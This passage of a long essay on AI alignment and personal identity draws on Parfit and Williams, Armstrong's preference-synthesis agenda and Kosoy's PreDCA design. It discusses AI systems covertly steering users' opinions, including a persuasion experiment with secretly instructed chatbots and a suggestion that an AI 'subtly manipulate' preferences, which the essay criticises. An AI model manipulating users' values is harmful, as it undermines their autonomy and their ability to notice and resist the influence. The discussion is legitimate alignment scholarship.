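Perhaps we can distinguish Bob from Diana by how each of them changes, if not by the numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sorts preference changes by cause. Some come from learning new facts or thinking harder, and in those cases an assistant could aim for what the user would want if she were better informed. Others come from drift, as when tastes shift over the years for no particular reason, from volition, as when a person practises an art form in order to appreciate it, or from transformation, as when she adopts a new way of life. In these cases the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones, so more information wouldn't help an assistant decide which to serve. People's preferences can also adapt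 to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and few would want an assistant to defer to those preferences.

In her work on what she calls the value change problem, Nora Ammann proposes that a change in someone's values is illegitimate, roughly, if it harms their ability to intervene in how their values change. An AI that fed Bob conspiracy theories and hid the rebuttals would fail this test, because he couldn't check what was happening to him. A nudge that Diana can see and ignore would pass. The test is more attractive than simply privileging one state, because it doesn't require judging whether energetic people have better values than tired ones.

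The test is harder to apply to gradual influence. Alice keeps her ability to intervene in the sense that she can close the app whenever she likes, but the assistant may have soothed her so well that she never thinks of doing so. It is unclear whether this harms her ability or only gives her no occasion to use it, and a system that learned to stay just within what the test permits could still change her a great deal. Carroll and colleagues' model would need to be extended to express the test, because its reward functions score the AI's actions and don't directly score changes in a person's state of mind.

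In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers try to control how a person's preferences change over time. They argue that an AI can't simply discover a finished set of preferences, because using the system helps to form them. They also separate preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. This helps with cravings, since Alice's wish for a burger is in a different layer from her wish to be healthy. Among other things, Kanwal and Tran want changes in preference to be coherent, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. But Bob the conspiracy theorist might endorse his conversion after hours of sincere reflection, so someone still has to decide whether the endorsement should come from Bob as he was before the conversion or as he is after it.

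More radically, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an assistant shouldn't take its user's preferences as its target at all. Instead, it should meet standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. Developers already do something like this for narrow purposes. When they train a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers, they usually ask those people which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would personally like to receive.

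Roles distinguish the two cases, which the numbers could not do. Pushing a reluctant client is part of a personal trainer's job, and Diana presumably knew this when she signed up, whereas nobody thinks that turning readers into conspiracy theorists is part of a news service's job. The proposal is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, whose role is still unsettled. Derek could just as reasonably want an assistant that held him to his ambitions as one that let him give them up. Setting a standard for good assistants would require deciding how long one should keep encouraging him after he starts to hate poetry, which again raises the question of whether his earlier or later self has authority.

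### How steady people's answers are

An assistant that updates on every new answer may treat a slip as a change of values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, measured how often people contradict themselves on a serious moral question. They described pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked participants which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

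Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several features in their favour.

Those figures include contradictions within a single session, so they don't measure only changes of mind. A person whose views never change but who answers one question in ten by mistake would give conflicting answers to a repeated question 18 per cent of the time. To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how well the models agreed. Agreement fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

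Participants varied widely around these averages. The researchers split them by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median, and found 147 people who were stable on both measures and 153 who were unstable on both. Predictors trained separately on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points.

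Some participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should give more weight to their early answers, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case it should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues admit that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, however many an AI collects, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical decisions over two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about how a user's values might change over decades.

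### How far a chatbot can move people

Bob changes completely after one exposure, which real people seldom do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot could change people's opinions in fairly ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot service, paid registered voters from three American states to use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

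| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The one-point shift is not distinguishable from zero. The covert effect on the broader measure of attitudes was barely statistically significant by the researchers' one-sided test.

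This is partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw one. But even among people whom the covert chatbot reached, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations. Those whose earlier conversations offered more openings to mention basic income heard more of the arguments but didn't shift any further. A passing remark probably influences people much less than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were a little less willing to keep using it.

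These results are more reassuring about a company that slips opinions into a chatbot's instructions than they are about Bob. The researchers told their chatbot which way to push on one political issue, limited it to one mention in each relevant conversation and did not train it to be persuasive. A system under real-time reward could pursue any change that made its user easier to satisfy, and could learn from millions of conversations which changes worked. Velez and colleagues did not test such a system. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

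The open conversation had about ten times the effect, although the researchers measured it immediately afterwards and some of it may have faded. It was also more legitimate by Ammann's test, because people could see that the chatbot was arguing with them and could argue back. An assistant that limited how much it changed its users' preferences would have to hold back most in the conversations where they could best defend themselves.

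## A person modified step by step

Ines is forty, shy, devout and fond of company. She plays the cello badly and loves it. Suppose her character consists of forty traits, and once a year she pays for an enhancement that replaces one of them with one she expects to like better. The first removes her shyness. Later ones give her a steadier temper, a gift for mathematics and a taste for solitude. She looks forward to each change and is glad of it afterwards. At eighty she has none of the traits she had at forty. She thinks religion is childish and music is noise, and her younger self would have disliked her.

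Nobody deceived Ines or changed her to make her easier to satisfy. Each step also passes Pettigrew's test for nudges, because she approves of it both before and after. Checking each step separately would not reveal whether the whole series passes, and it might not, since Ines at forty could well refuse the forty enhancements if a clinic offered them as a package.

If we count only traits, Ines's connectedness to herself a year later is always 39/40, or 0.975, while her connectedness at forty to the woman of eighty is zero. Psychological continuity is never broken, so on the usual psychological accounts the woman of eighty is Ines. Animalists agree, provided the treatments keep the same organism alive, though it is still tempting to say that Ines no longer exists.

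### Fear that reaches through every change

*The Self and the Future* (Williams 1970) tells one story in two ways. In one telling, two men, A and B, enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. The person who comes out with B's body has A's character and seems to remember A's life, and the reverse is true of the person with A's body. Before they go in, an experimenter says he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks each man to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money.

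Suppose A asks for B's body to be spared, B asks for A's to be spared, and the experimenter tortures the person with B's body. That person remembers asking for the opposite and complains that he did so to avoid being tortured. The person with A's body congratulates himself on choosing wisely. It seems that the men have swapped bodies. If A had hoped the experiment would rid him of his anxiety, and B had hoped to lose some frightful memories, each would still have his old trouble in his new body.

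In the other telling, someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten the warning, then that you will have forgotten everything else, and then that you will have false memories copied from another man's brain. None of this is comforting. Yet it describes exactly what happened to A's body in the first telling. Williams breaks the change into six versions, each followed by the torture of the person with A's body:

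| Version | What the experimenter does first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives A total amnesia |
| 2 | Also changes A's character |
| 3 | Also gives A invented memories |
| 4 | Makes the new character and memories match those of a real man, B |
| 5 | Copies them from B's brain, leaving B as he was |
| 6 | Does the same, and also gives B's body A's character and memories |

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in version 1, and it is hard to find a later version in which he should stop fearing it. Version 6 differs from version 5 only in what happens to B's body. If A escapes the torture in version 6 because he is now in B's body, then the victim in version 5, who is exactly like the victim in version 6, isn't A either. Anyone who accepts that A no longer exists in version 5 has to say at which step he ceased to exist.

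Williams relies on the principle that a psychological change doesn't protect a person from future pain unless, like unconsciousness, it rules out pain altogether. He doesn't extend this to everything people fear. A man terrified of heights has less reason to dread standing on a mountain if he will lose the terror first. By the same reasoning, Ines at forty should fear pain at eighty as much as anyone does, but she has little reason to save for concert tickets for that age. An assistant that discounted all her later experiences according to how connected she is to them would be roughly right about the concerts but would give too little weight to the pain.

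Williams also noticed that his two tellings reverse what people tend to expect. Describing the men from outside makes psychology seem decisive, while addressing the victim as "you" makes the body seem decisive. This reversal has attracted much of the later discussion and is the focus of Ninan's *Williams on the Self and the Future* (2021). It is a problem for a designer who hopes to settle the referent by asking users, since they might answer differently if the question said "you" instead of "Ines". Williams himself leaned towards following the body, but thought this risky.

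### The combined spectrum

Parfit answers Williams by turning Williams's case into a range of possible operations. In the *Psychological Spectrum*, a surgeon can flip any number of switches in Parfit's brain, each of which replaces a few of his memories and a little of his character with Napoleon's. Flipping one or two would only give him some delusions and a worse temper. It is hard to believe that any one further switch would end his life, so it seems he would survive even the last operation, which flips them all and makes him mentally just like Napoleon.

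In the *Physical Spectrum*, surgeons leave a person's psychology alone and replace some percentage of his cells with exact duplicates. As in Chalmers's argument about gradual uploading, there is no plausible point at which replacing 1 per cent more would kill him, so most people find survival at 100 per cent the least implausible conclusion. This suggests that physical continuity is unnecessary for survival, just as the *Psychological Spectrum* suggests that psychological continuity is unnecessary.

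Parfit's *Combined Spectrum* removes physical and psychological continuity together. Near one end, surgeons replace a few of Parfit's cells with different ones. He wakes up with a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life, a new enjoyment of acting and eyes slightly more like hers. In later cases, the more cells they replace, the more the resulting person resembles Garbo at thirty. At the far end, they destroy Parfit's brain and body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. Nothing connects him with that woman, so he plainly does not survive. Small steps that each seem harmless therefore lead from a clear case of survival to a clear case of death.

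One could conclude that there is a sharp line somewhere, so that replacing a few more cells, with one more small change of character, would make the difference between living and dying. No experiment could find this line. At some point in the series of cases, the person who woke up would first deny being Parfit, but people can be wrong about who they are. Parfit finds a sharp line harder to believe in than the reductionist view, on which "Will it be me?" is an *empty question* in the middle cases. The possible answers would only be different descriptions of the same outcome, as with Ana's division. We already think this about heaps of sand, which have no exact minimum number of grains.

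Williams had anticipated this kind of answer and thought it useless to the person awaiting torture. If A hears that one of five people will be hurt, he can feel a mixture of fear and hope, because it will eventually turn out to be him or somebody else. But if the question of whether he will be the victim has no answer, it will never turn out either way. He also can't expect to be partly in pain, since the victim will be fully in pain. Williams thinks drawing a line by convention is even worse. Lawyers can decide who owns a piece of property after a strange series of changes, but their decision can't give A a reason to stop being afraid.

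Parfit agrees that an arbitrary line can't matter that much, and takes this as a sign that identity isn't what matters. Williams's objection still has some force, because we seem unable to imagine a pain that is neither ours nor someone else's. But that may only reflect the limits of our imagination. The Combined Spectrum shows that fear of the future pain has to end somewhere, and anyone who insists on an exact point should be able to say what is special about it.

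Parfit's spectra describe alternative operations on the same man, whereas Ines has forty operations one after another. Suppose her enhancements also replaced a fortieth of her cells each year with different ones, a process similar in form to gradual uploading. The woman of eighty would share no cell or trait with Ines at forty, but would be physically and psychologically continuous with her. If surgeons made all these changes in one afternoon, Ines would be in Parfit's position at the Garbo end of the spectrum. If continuity is what matters, spreading the changes over forty years saves her life, but if what matters is connectedness, it makes no difference to what Ines at forty has reason to care about in the woman of eighty.

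### Whether there is always an answer

Non-reductionists think that Ines either reaches eighty or doesn't, even if no one can find out which. In *Our Soul Makes Us Who We Are*, Swinburne (2021) argues that any theory based on degrees of continuity has to choose an arbitrary degree as the cutoff for identity. He holds that a later person must be either wholly Ines or not Ines at all, so he makes her identity depend on a non-physical, indivisible soul.

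Schwenkler (2021), in *No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*, examines the argument for souls in Swinburne's 2019 book. Surgeons put half the brain of a woman called Alexandra into the body of someone who has lost half of her own. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The patient who wakes up either is Alexandra or is not.
2. Something about her must make the difference.
3. It can't be a physical part, because she would have the same parts, with the same history, in either case.
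4. It can't be one of her mental or physical properties, for the same reason.
5. So it must be a non-physical part, her soul.

Schwenkler objects that steps 3 and 4 assume that the same parts and properties could belong either to Alexandra or to someone else. Neither "she is Alexandra" nor "she is not Alexandra" contradicts itself, but one of them may still be impossible. Someone who doesn't believe in souls can say that the patient's parts and history settle who she is, even if nobody can state the rule. Schwenkler also doubts that we know enough about brains to be sure what such an operation would produce.

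He suspects that identity can't be analysed, and illustrates this with the deliberately unhelpful theory that a later person is Ines if and only if she either remembers or has forgotten what Ines did. The theory is true, because only Ines can forget what Ines did, but it is circular in the way Butler complained of, so it would be no use to an assistant.

Parfit thinks it indefensible to reject souls and still insist on a definite answer, because nothing would then determine where the line falls. Schwenkler can reply that nothing has to, which is consistent but leaves the line's location unexplained. Parfit grants that we could have had reason to believe in souls. If surgeons had found that replacing more and more of a brain left the mind intact until some critical point, at which it changed completely, they would have had evidence that the mind depended on something other than the brain.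 We have good reason to expect traits to disappear gradually instead. A believer in souls can still hold the Featureless Cartesian View, on which Ines's soul might remain while her traits change.

Suppose the assistant can prevent 10 points of pain for the woman at sixty, after twenty enhancements. A reductionist who weights everything by connectedness counts this as 5, because half of Ines's traits remain. A non-reductionist who is sure that Ines disappears at one of the forty steps, but not which one, also counts it as 5, because there is an even chance that she is still there. Williams would count the full 10, as would a non-reductionist who thought that her soul stayed throughout. There seems to be no evidence for choosing between the two non-reductionist figures.

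### Wanting to become posthuman

Ines's treatments follow a path that *transhumanists* recommend. They hope people will first use moderate enhancements, such as brain implants, and later replace their nervous systems with artificial ones, becoming "posthumans" with far longer and better lives. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that the usual case for this path depends on two incompatible views of identity.

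People usually want to become posthuman so that they themselves will avoid death and enjoy the result. Weir follows Parfit in holding that your own survival matters in this way only if non-reductionism is true. But transhumanists usually think you would survive because they take a person to be a pattern of memories, values and other traits, which the technology could preserve. This view is reductionist, and if they give it up, they have no obvious way to tell whether the person who wakes up is you or a replacement.

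Reductionists could still insist that survival matters. Ernest Sosa, an American philosopher, imagines someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for six-sided solids with square faces. When he learns that they are the same thing, he should start to value the solids, and Sosa thinks we should likewise start to value whatever continuity turns out to make up our survival. Weir replies with someone who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is only violet quartz, he can reasonably value it less. The better comparison depends on why people care about their futures. Someone whose concern rests on belief in a soul resembles the amethyst collector, but plenty of people want to be alive next year without having any such theory.

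Transhumanists could instead accept non-reductionism and rely on Chalmers's argument that a person would survive each small step of gradual uploading. Weir answers that he could probably survive the replacement of 1 per cent of his brain by a Lego brick, but not of all of it. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits would perform the functions of the neurons they replace, but Weir thinks this helps the argument only if preserving the brain's functions preserves the person, which is the point in dispute. He also denies that a superintelligent AI could settle the matter, because if identity is a fact beyond the physical and psychological ones, no amount of computing could derive it from them.

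The remaining option is to stop promising survival and instead value successors who carry on one's memories and plans. Weir expects few people to find this attractive, and says he would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. A reductionist can give Parfit's reply that an upload may be about as good as ordinary survival. But Weir also points out that people who value continuity have reason to prefer enhancements that change them very little.

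Suppose Ines's life at forty is worth 10 points, each enhancement adds 1, and she discounts the value of each possible life according to how connected she is to it.

| Enhancements | Value of the life | Connectedness to Ines at forty | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 15 | 25 | 0.625 | 15.6 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Fifteen enhancements give the highest score, so Ines plans to stop there, as Weir would predict. But after the fifteenth, she repeats the calculation, now measuring connectedness from her new character, and finds that seven or eight more would be best. She keeps revising the plan and stops only after about thirty, with a life that her first self valued no more than having no enhancements. Caring about continuity makes her cautious, but it holds her to her original plan only if the self that made it keeps its authority.

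### A utility function for one moment

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda in 2019 for building a utility function that represents one person at one time, *t*. In an interview about it, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he starts from a mathematical result he had helped to prove, that nobody can work out both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour alone. If Ines pours a second glass of wine, she may want it, or she may want to stop but be unable to.

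Armstrong therefore assumes that people's preferences are in the mental models they use to compare possibilities. In a *partial preference*, a person compares two situations that differ in one respect and ignores nearly everything else. Ines might prefer seeing a film with a friend to seeing it alone, without considering how that preference would apply in a world with no cinemas.

At any moment she is thinking about very few such comparisons, so the AI also has to estimate how she would answer *one-step hypothetical questions*, which are short enough not to put her in an unusual state of mind. One example is whether she would like to be less shy. A long description of the pleasures of boldness would not qualify, because it could create the preference the AI is trying to discover. An AI that benefited from particular answers would also have a reason to steer her towards them.

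This restriction matters for Ines. If the AI asks her at forty whether she wants to become someone with none of her present traits, she will probably say no. If it leads her through the enhancements one at a time, it can get forty yeses. Armstrong's method would use the single question about the whole change. But he also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may break down, so her refusal might not count for much. He suggests giving such situations a slight negative score instead, which would at least correctly count against the change.

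The AI then builds the utility function in several steps:

1. It groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover every possible situation.
2. It puts the results on a common scale and adds them up, with weights for how strongly she holds them.
3. It adjusts the weights using her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to be less envious.
4. It lets some meta-preferences change the method itself, for instance if she wants simple principles to count for more.

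The resulting function leaves out wishes that rest on factual mistakes. If Ines wants to marry a man only because she wrongly thinks he will make her happy, the function keeps her wish for happiness and counts against marrying him. Correcting such mistakes doesn't make her a better person, so if she is selfish, the function will reflect her selfishness.

Armstrong acknowledges that people's preferences vary over short periods without making them feel like someone else, so it may be better to average over some stretch of time. A short period gives too much weight to passing urges, and a long one allows more time for drift and manipulation. Suppose Ines normally scores weekly visits to her sister at 6, but at −8 for an hour after a quarrel. A preference function built from that hour would keep them apart permanently. Averaging over the whole day gives 5.4. If an enhancement at fifty replaces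 her love of company, so that she scores the visits at −2 from then on, an average from forty to sixty gives 2, which doesn't match how she felt at any time in those twenty years.

After the agenda was published, one reader asked how standard machine learning could extend a preference for happy experiences to every possible physical system, when nobody knows which systems have experiences. Armstrong replied that this was part of an earlier task, connecting the symbols in a person's head with things in the world, and agreed that machine learning could not yet do it. He proposes to interpret these symbols by what normally goes with them. One of them is "I", which in ordinary life goes with one body, one set of memories and one character that changes slowly. After forty enhancements, these would no longer go together, so the method would be least reliable when it was unclear what "I" referred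 to.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the scheme has too many parts designed by hand. Image recognition researchers also spent years designing features by hand, then got better results from bigger models with more computing power. The response raises particular doubts about meta-preferences, because people often recommend principles for revising their values that would be disastrous if applied. Armstrong's agenda offers some protection against this, since a strong general preference, such as not wanting everyone to die, should outweigh a bad conclusion from an abstract principle. He also told the Future of Life Institute that any method of achieving real alignment will have to solve most of the same problems "directly or indirectly", while admitting that his claim depended heavily on that phrase.

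The comparison with image recognition is a good reason to let a large model learn what Ines means by "shy" or "devout". It is less helpful for deciding which month of her life the answers should come from, because more data would add detail about every month without settling which one to use.

### Preferences about who to be

Some of Ines's preferences concern the world, such as wanting less poverty. Others concern what sort of person she is, such as wanting to be kind or to believe only what is true. Armstrong calls these *identity preferences*, and his agenda includes them in the utility function. He thinks they are more fragile than preferences about the world and may need to be combined differently.

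He explains the difference with his own case. He values reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and would accept working on only one of them if that did the most good. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but would object to a life in which he never read again, however generous it made him. Adding up scores allows a big gain in one trait to pay for the loss of another. A *smooth minimum* stays close to the lowest score, so it mostly prevents this. With equal weights, his version for two scores *a* and *b* is:

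*S*(*a*, *b*) = (*a*e^(−*a*) + *b*e^(−*b*)) ÷ (e^(−*a*) + e^(−*b*))

Suppose Ines wants to be both kind and musical, and has to choose between two enhancements.

| | Kindness | Music | Sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain in kindness | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Moderate gains in both | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4.24 |

The sum favours making her a saint who hardly plays music, while the smooth minimum favours the balanced change. The smooth minimum suits a person who would feel that losing music meant losing part of herself.

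However, the formula can lower an enhancement's overall score when one of its individual scores rises. An enhancement that scored 10 for kindness and 4 for music would get 4.01, while one that scored 6 and 4 would get 4.24. Another smooth minimum, −ln(e^(−*a*) + e^(−*b*)), avoids this by giving them 4.00 and 3.87. Armstrong's version also depends on the scale. If Ines divides all the scores in the table by a hundred, the large gain in kindness scores higher, at 0.053 against 0.050, because the formula behaves almost like an average when the numbers are small. Armstrong says that the person's own trade-offs should ultimately decide how to combine her preferences, so he could treat both faults as reasons to choose the formula and scale more carefully.

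A smooth minimum would have slowed the changes in Ines, since any enhancement that removed a trait she cared about would have scored badly. But it protects only the traits she cares about at *t*. If the AI builds a new function after each enhancement, she may come to care less about music before she loses it, and the formula will then no longer protect it.

### Stable values and the wish to grow

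Armstrong admits that identity preferences and meta-preferences may not capture everything people mean by identity. If they don't, he thinks designers must account for identity some other way, or humanity might disappear while its preferences were satisfied. He cites Nick Bostrom's scenario of *mindless outsourcers*, in which people hand over more and more of their important mental functions to automated systems, until nothing of the people remains.

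Ines could change herself step by step while keeping all her goals. She might let software remember her appointments, then write to her friends, then decide which friends to keep, and finally work out what she wants. Each step would save her time, and the software might satisfy every preference she had at *t*. The Combined Spectrum ends with a different person, Greta Garbo, but this series could end with no person at all. A utility function could rule that out only if it gave weight to Ines doing some of these things herself, and she might never have thought to want that while nobody could do them for her.

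Armstrong wants a utility function partly because he expects it to be stable. Preferences that don't fit a utility function tend to drift in directions nobody controls, or to make people waste resources by working against themselves. But many people regard moral growth as part of who they are, and a function that fixed Ines's values as they were when she was forty would frustrate the wish to keep growing.

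He thinks a person with stable values can still grow in some ways. Ines can gain skills and knowledge, and some moral learning consists of learning facts. If she wants whichever political system makes people flourish, she can become an anarchist when she learns that anarchism does, without changing her basic aim. She could also agree to shift her values a little towards a political party's in return for the party shifting towards hers.

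Other growth is harder to preserve. A setting that made Ines slightly less selfish each year would seem to Armstrong like a cheat, because she would already know how she was going to change. The function could instead let her values change freely within limits. But changing goals part-way is inefficient, so an AI might leave her able to change while making sure she never did. To prevent this, the function would have to assign enough value to actual changes to outweigh the inefficiency. Someone would also have to set the limits. If Ines at forty allowed ten of her traits to change, she would reach the limit at fifty and might sincerely want an eleventh enhancement.

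She might also reject the function just because a machine had told her what she really wanted. Armstrong expects nearly everyone to feel some of this resistance. He suggests involving people in building their functions. He also suggests that if the function seemed safe, designers might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" a person's preferences towards it. When a reader asked why, he replied that human preferences are inconsistent, so people would insist that their true preferences were slightly different from whatever the AI proposed.

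This answer is troubling because it would allow the kind of influence that one-step questions were meant to prevent. Another comment in the same discussion proposed letting people alter their functions whenever they thought they wanted to, and trusting them to learn from the results. That would be more honest, and people might trust the AI more. It would also let Ines approve all forty enhancements.

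## A design that picks out the user by cause

In Armstrong's method, someone must choose the person whose preferences the AI will serve and the moment *t* at which those preferences are taken. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a design in which the AI works out both from its own origin. The AI looks for the agents that could have prevented it from existing, picks the one with the closest early causal link to it, and serves the preferences that person's behaviour showed before the AI started. Nobody has built such a system. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy renames it Physicalist Superimitation and still describes it as informal.

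Suppose an engineer called Rosa starts an AI in her workshop at noon on a Monday. The AI has to work out that its user is Rosa, and not the cat under her desk or a stranger in Chile. It has to do this without anyone typing in her name, because it would then still have to work out what "Rosa" refers to.

### Which programs the world is running

PreDCA treats every agent, including Rosa, as a program. It relies on a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. An AI built on this theory has beliefs about the physical world and about what programs would output. To tell whether the world is running a program, it checks whether the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose Rosa's calculator is multiplying 17 by 23. If the answer were 392 instead of 391, the display would change, so the world is running that multiplication.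 If nobody is multiplying two particular hundred-digit numbers, a different answer would change nothing, so the world isn't running that one.

The AI locates itself in the world in the same way. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that might see a red room. If the agent's choice of which arm to lift on seeing a red room would affect the world, then the world contains that agent, looking at a red room.

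### From behaviour to a utility function

Most programs aren't trying to achieve anything, so the AI also needs a way to recognise agents and work out what they want. It tries out possible utility functions on each program. A function earns points if few random policies would satisfy it as well as the program does, and loses points if it takes a long description to state:

score = −log₂(*p*) − *K*

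Here *p* is the probability that a random policy would do at least as well, and *K* is the length in bits of the utility function's shortest description. Halving *p* adds one point to the score.

The penalty for length prevents the trick of explaining someone's choices by simply listing them. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) illustrates this with a shopper choosing from a basket. Suppose Rosa picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, and each time she could have picked any of sixteen kinds of fruit and vegetable, four of them red. Say that "pick red things" takes 3 bits to describe. The exact list takes 16 bits, because each of its four items takes 4 bits to pick out from the sixteen kinds.

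| Utility function | *p* | −log₂(*p*) | *K* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red things | 1/256 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato | 1/65,536 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Each extra point doubles a function's probability, so the AI would consider "Rosa likes red things" 32 times as likely as the exact list. Without the penalty, the exact list would score higher, and even a rock would count as very good at pursuing the goal of being that rock.

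The penalty is less reliable over a long life. Suppose the utility function "do exactly what Rosa's brain would do" takes 1,000 bits to describe. Each red pick adds 4 points to its score but only 2 to the score for liking red things. After 500 red picks, the imitation function leads by 1,000 to 997, and an AI that served it would try to reproduce Rosa's mistakes along with everything else she does. Kosoy's 2023 version replaces the random policies with the shortest program that does as well. Exact imitation then scores almost nothing, because a program that imitates Rosa is about as long as the utility function that rewards imitating her. But a reader pointed out that some very capable agents would also score low, since a general recipe for pursuing goals can be short. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic measure to account for running time as well as length.

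This is how Kosoy hopes to get round Armstrong's result that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how rational she is. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would fix its utility function almost completely, but the conjecture was false as she stated it. The scores of whatever follows an action the agent would never take can be changed without changing its behaviour. If Rosa would never agree to be uploaded, her behaviour fits a mild dislike of the idea as well as it fits a belief that uploading is death. Kosoy has suggested repairs, and the preference for short descriptions might favour one reading, but it is hard to see why the shorter one should match what Rosa thinks.

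### The engineer, the cat and the stranger

An agent is a *precursor* if there is some policy that, had the agent followed it, would have prevented the AI's code from ever running. This definition includes a great many agents. Soto mentions a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens that could have invaded long ago.

The design excludes any agent that exists only because of what the AI does. Otherwise, the AI could create an agent that is easy to please and make it the user.

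The AI chooses among the precursors by measuring causal links. It imagines one agent acting at random and calculates how much another agent's observations would reveal about the first agent's actions. Rosa can read every character the AI prints, and the AI can watch her reactions through a camera.

| | How it could have stopped the AI | Time for a signal to go from the AI to it and back | What it sees of the AI's output |
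|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Not starting it | Seconds | Every character |
| The cat | Gnawing through the cable | Seconds | A flickering light |
| The stranger | Flying over and smashing the computer | Days | Nothing at first |

The stranger is easy to rule out, but the cat is as close to the AI as Rosa is, so the AI has to consider how much information passes between it and each of them, or use a rough scientific model of a human being. In Kosoy's original outline, the AI would have combined the utility functions of all its human precursors, which could have included everyone who had ever lived. She added the test of causal nearness so that the AI could serve one user.

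In the 2023 version, the AI discards any hypothesis about the world that contains several users or none. If a cat in the room counted as an agent and was close enough to the AI, the true hypothesis would contain more than one user, and the AI would discard it. Kosoy warns that designers must make sure the room contains no other agents, or risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect.

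An AI that prefers simple explanations might also conclude that it is in a simulation run by somebody who wants to control it, and take the simulator for its user. Kosoy first proposed discarding any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Soto objected in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022) that simulators could resemble humans closely enough to pass, and that the AI would still have to search a vast space of hypotheses for the dangerous ones. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought a model of human beings was necessary. To fool the AI, a simulation would have to include Rosa responding to the AI as it responds to her, so she would still be close enough to count as a user. If the simulator were close enough too, there would be two users, and the AI would discard the hypothesis. Kosoy conceded that the AI might not recognize a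 crude simulation of Rosa as an agent. Her reply is promising, but she has not yet turned it into a theorem, as she hopes to.

### Only the unmodified count

Kosoy considers the worry that the AI will modify people to make them easier to satisfy. She answers that only the people who existed before the modification are precursors, so there is no problem.

Suppose that on Monday Rosa scores a life with a helpful assistant at 8 and a life of drugged contentment at −50. Once drugged, she would score the drugged life at 100, so an AI that used her latest preferences would have a reason to drug her. An AI using PreDCA learns what she wants from what she did before it could influence her, so it scores the drugged life at −50 whatever she comes to think of it. As Soto notes, Rosa also doesn't send the AI rewards, so it has no reward channel to tamper with.

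PreDCA improves on this by removing the reward for changing Rosa's mind, but "no problem" is too strong, because the AI may still change her mind as a side effect of giving her what she wanted on Monday. The design resembles the objective that scores everything by a user's initial preferences, and an AI with that objective could still push Derek into a life as a poet that he would come to hate.

A drawback of this design is that it locks in the user's earlier preferences. Suppose that on Monday Rosa gives keeping her workshop a score of 5, and that ten years later she wants to sell it. Her new wish counts only if she also cared on Monday about getting whatever she might later want. If she scored that at 3, the AI keeps the workshop, and if she scored it at 6, the AI sells it. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far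 as the utility function it inferred requires.

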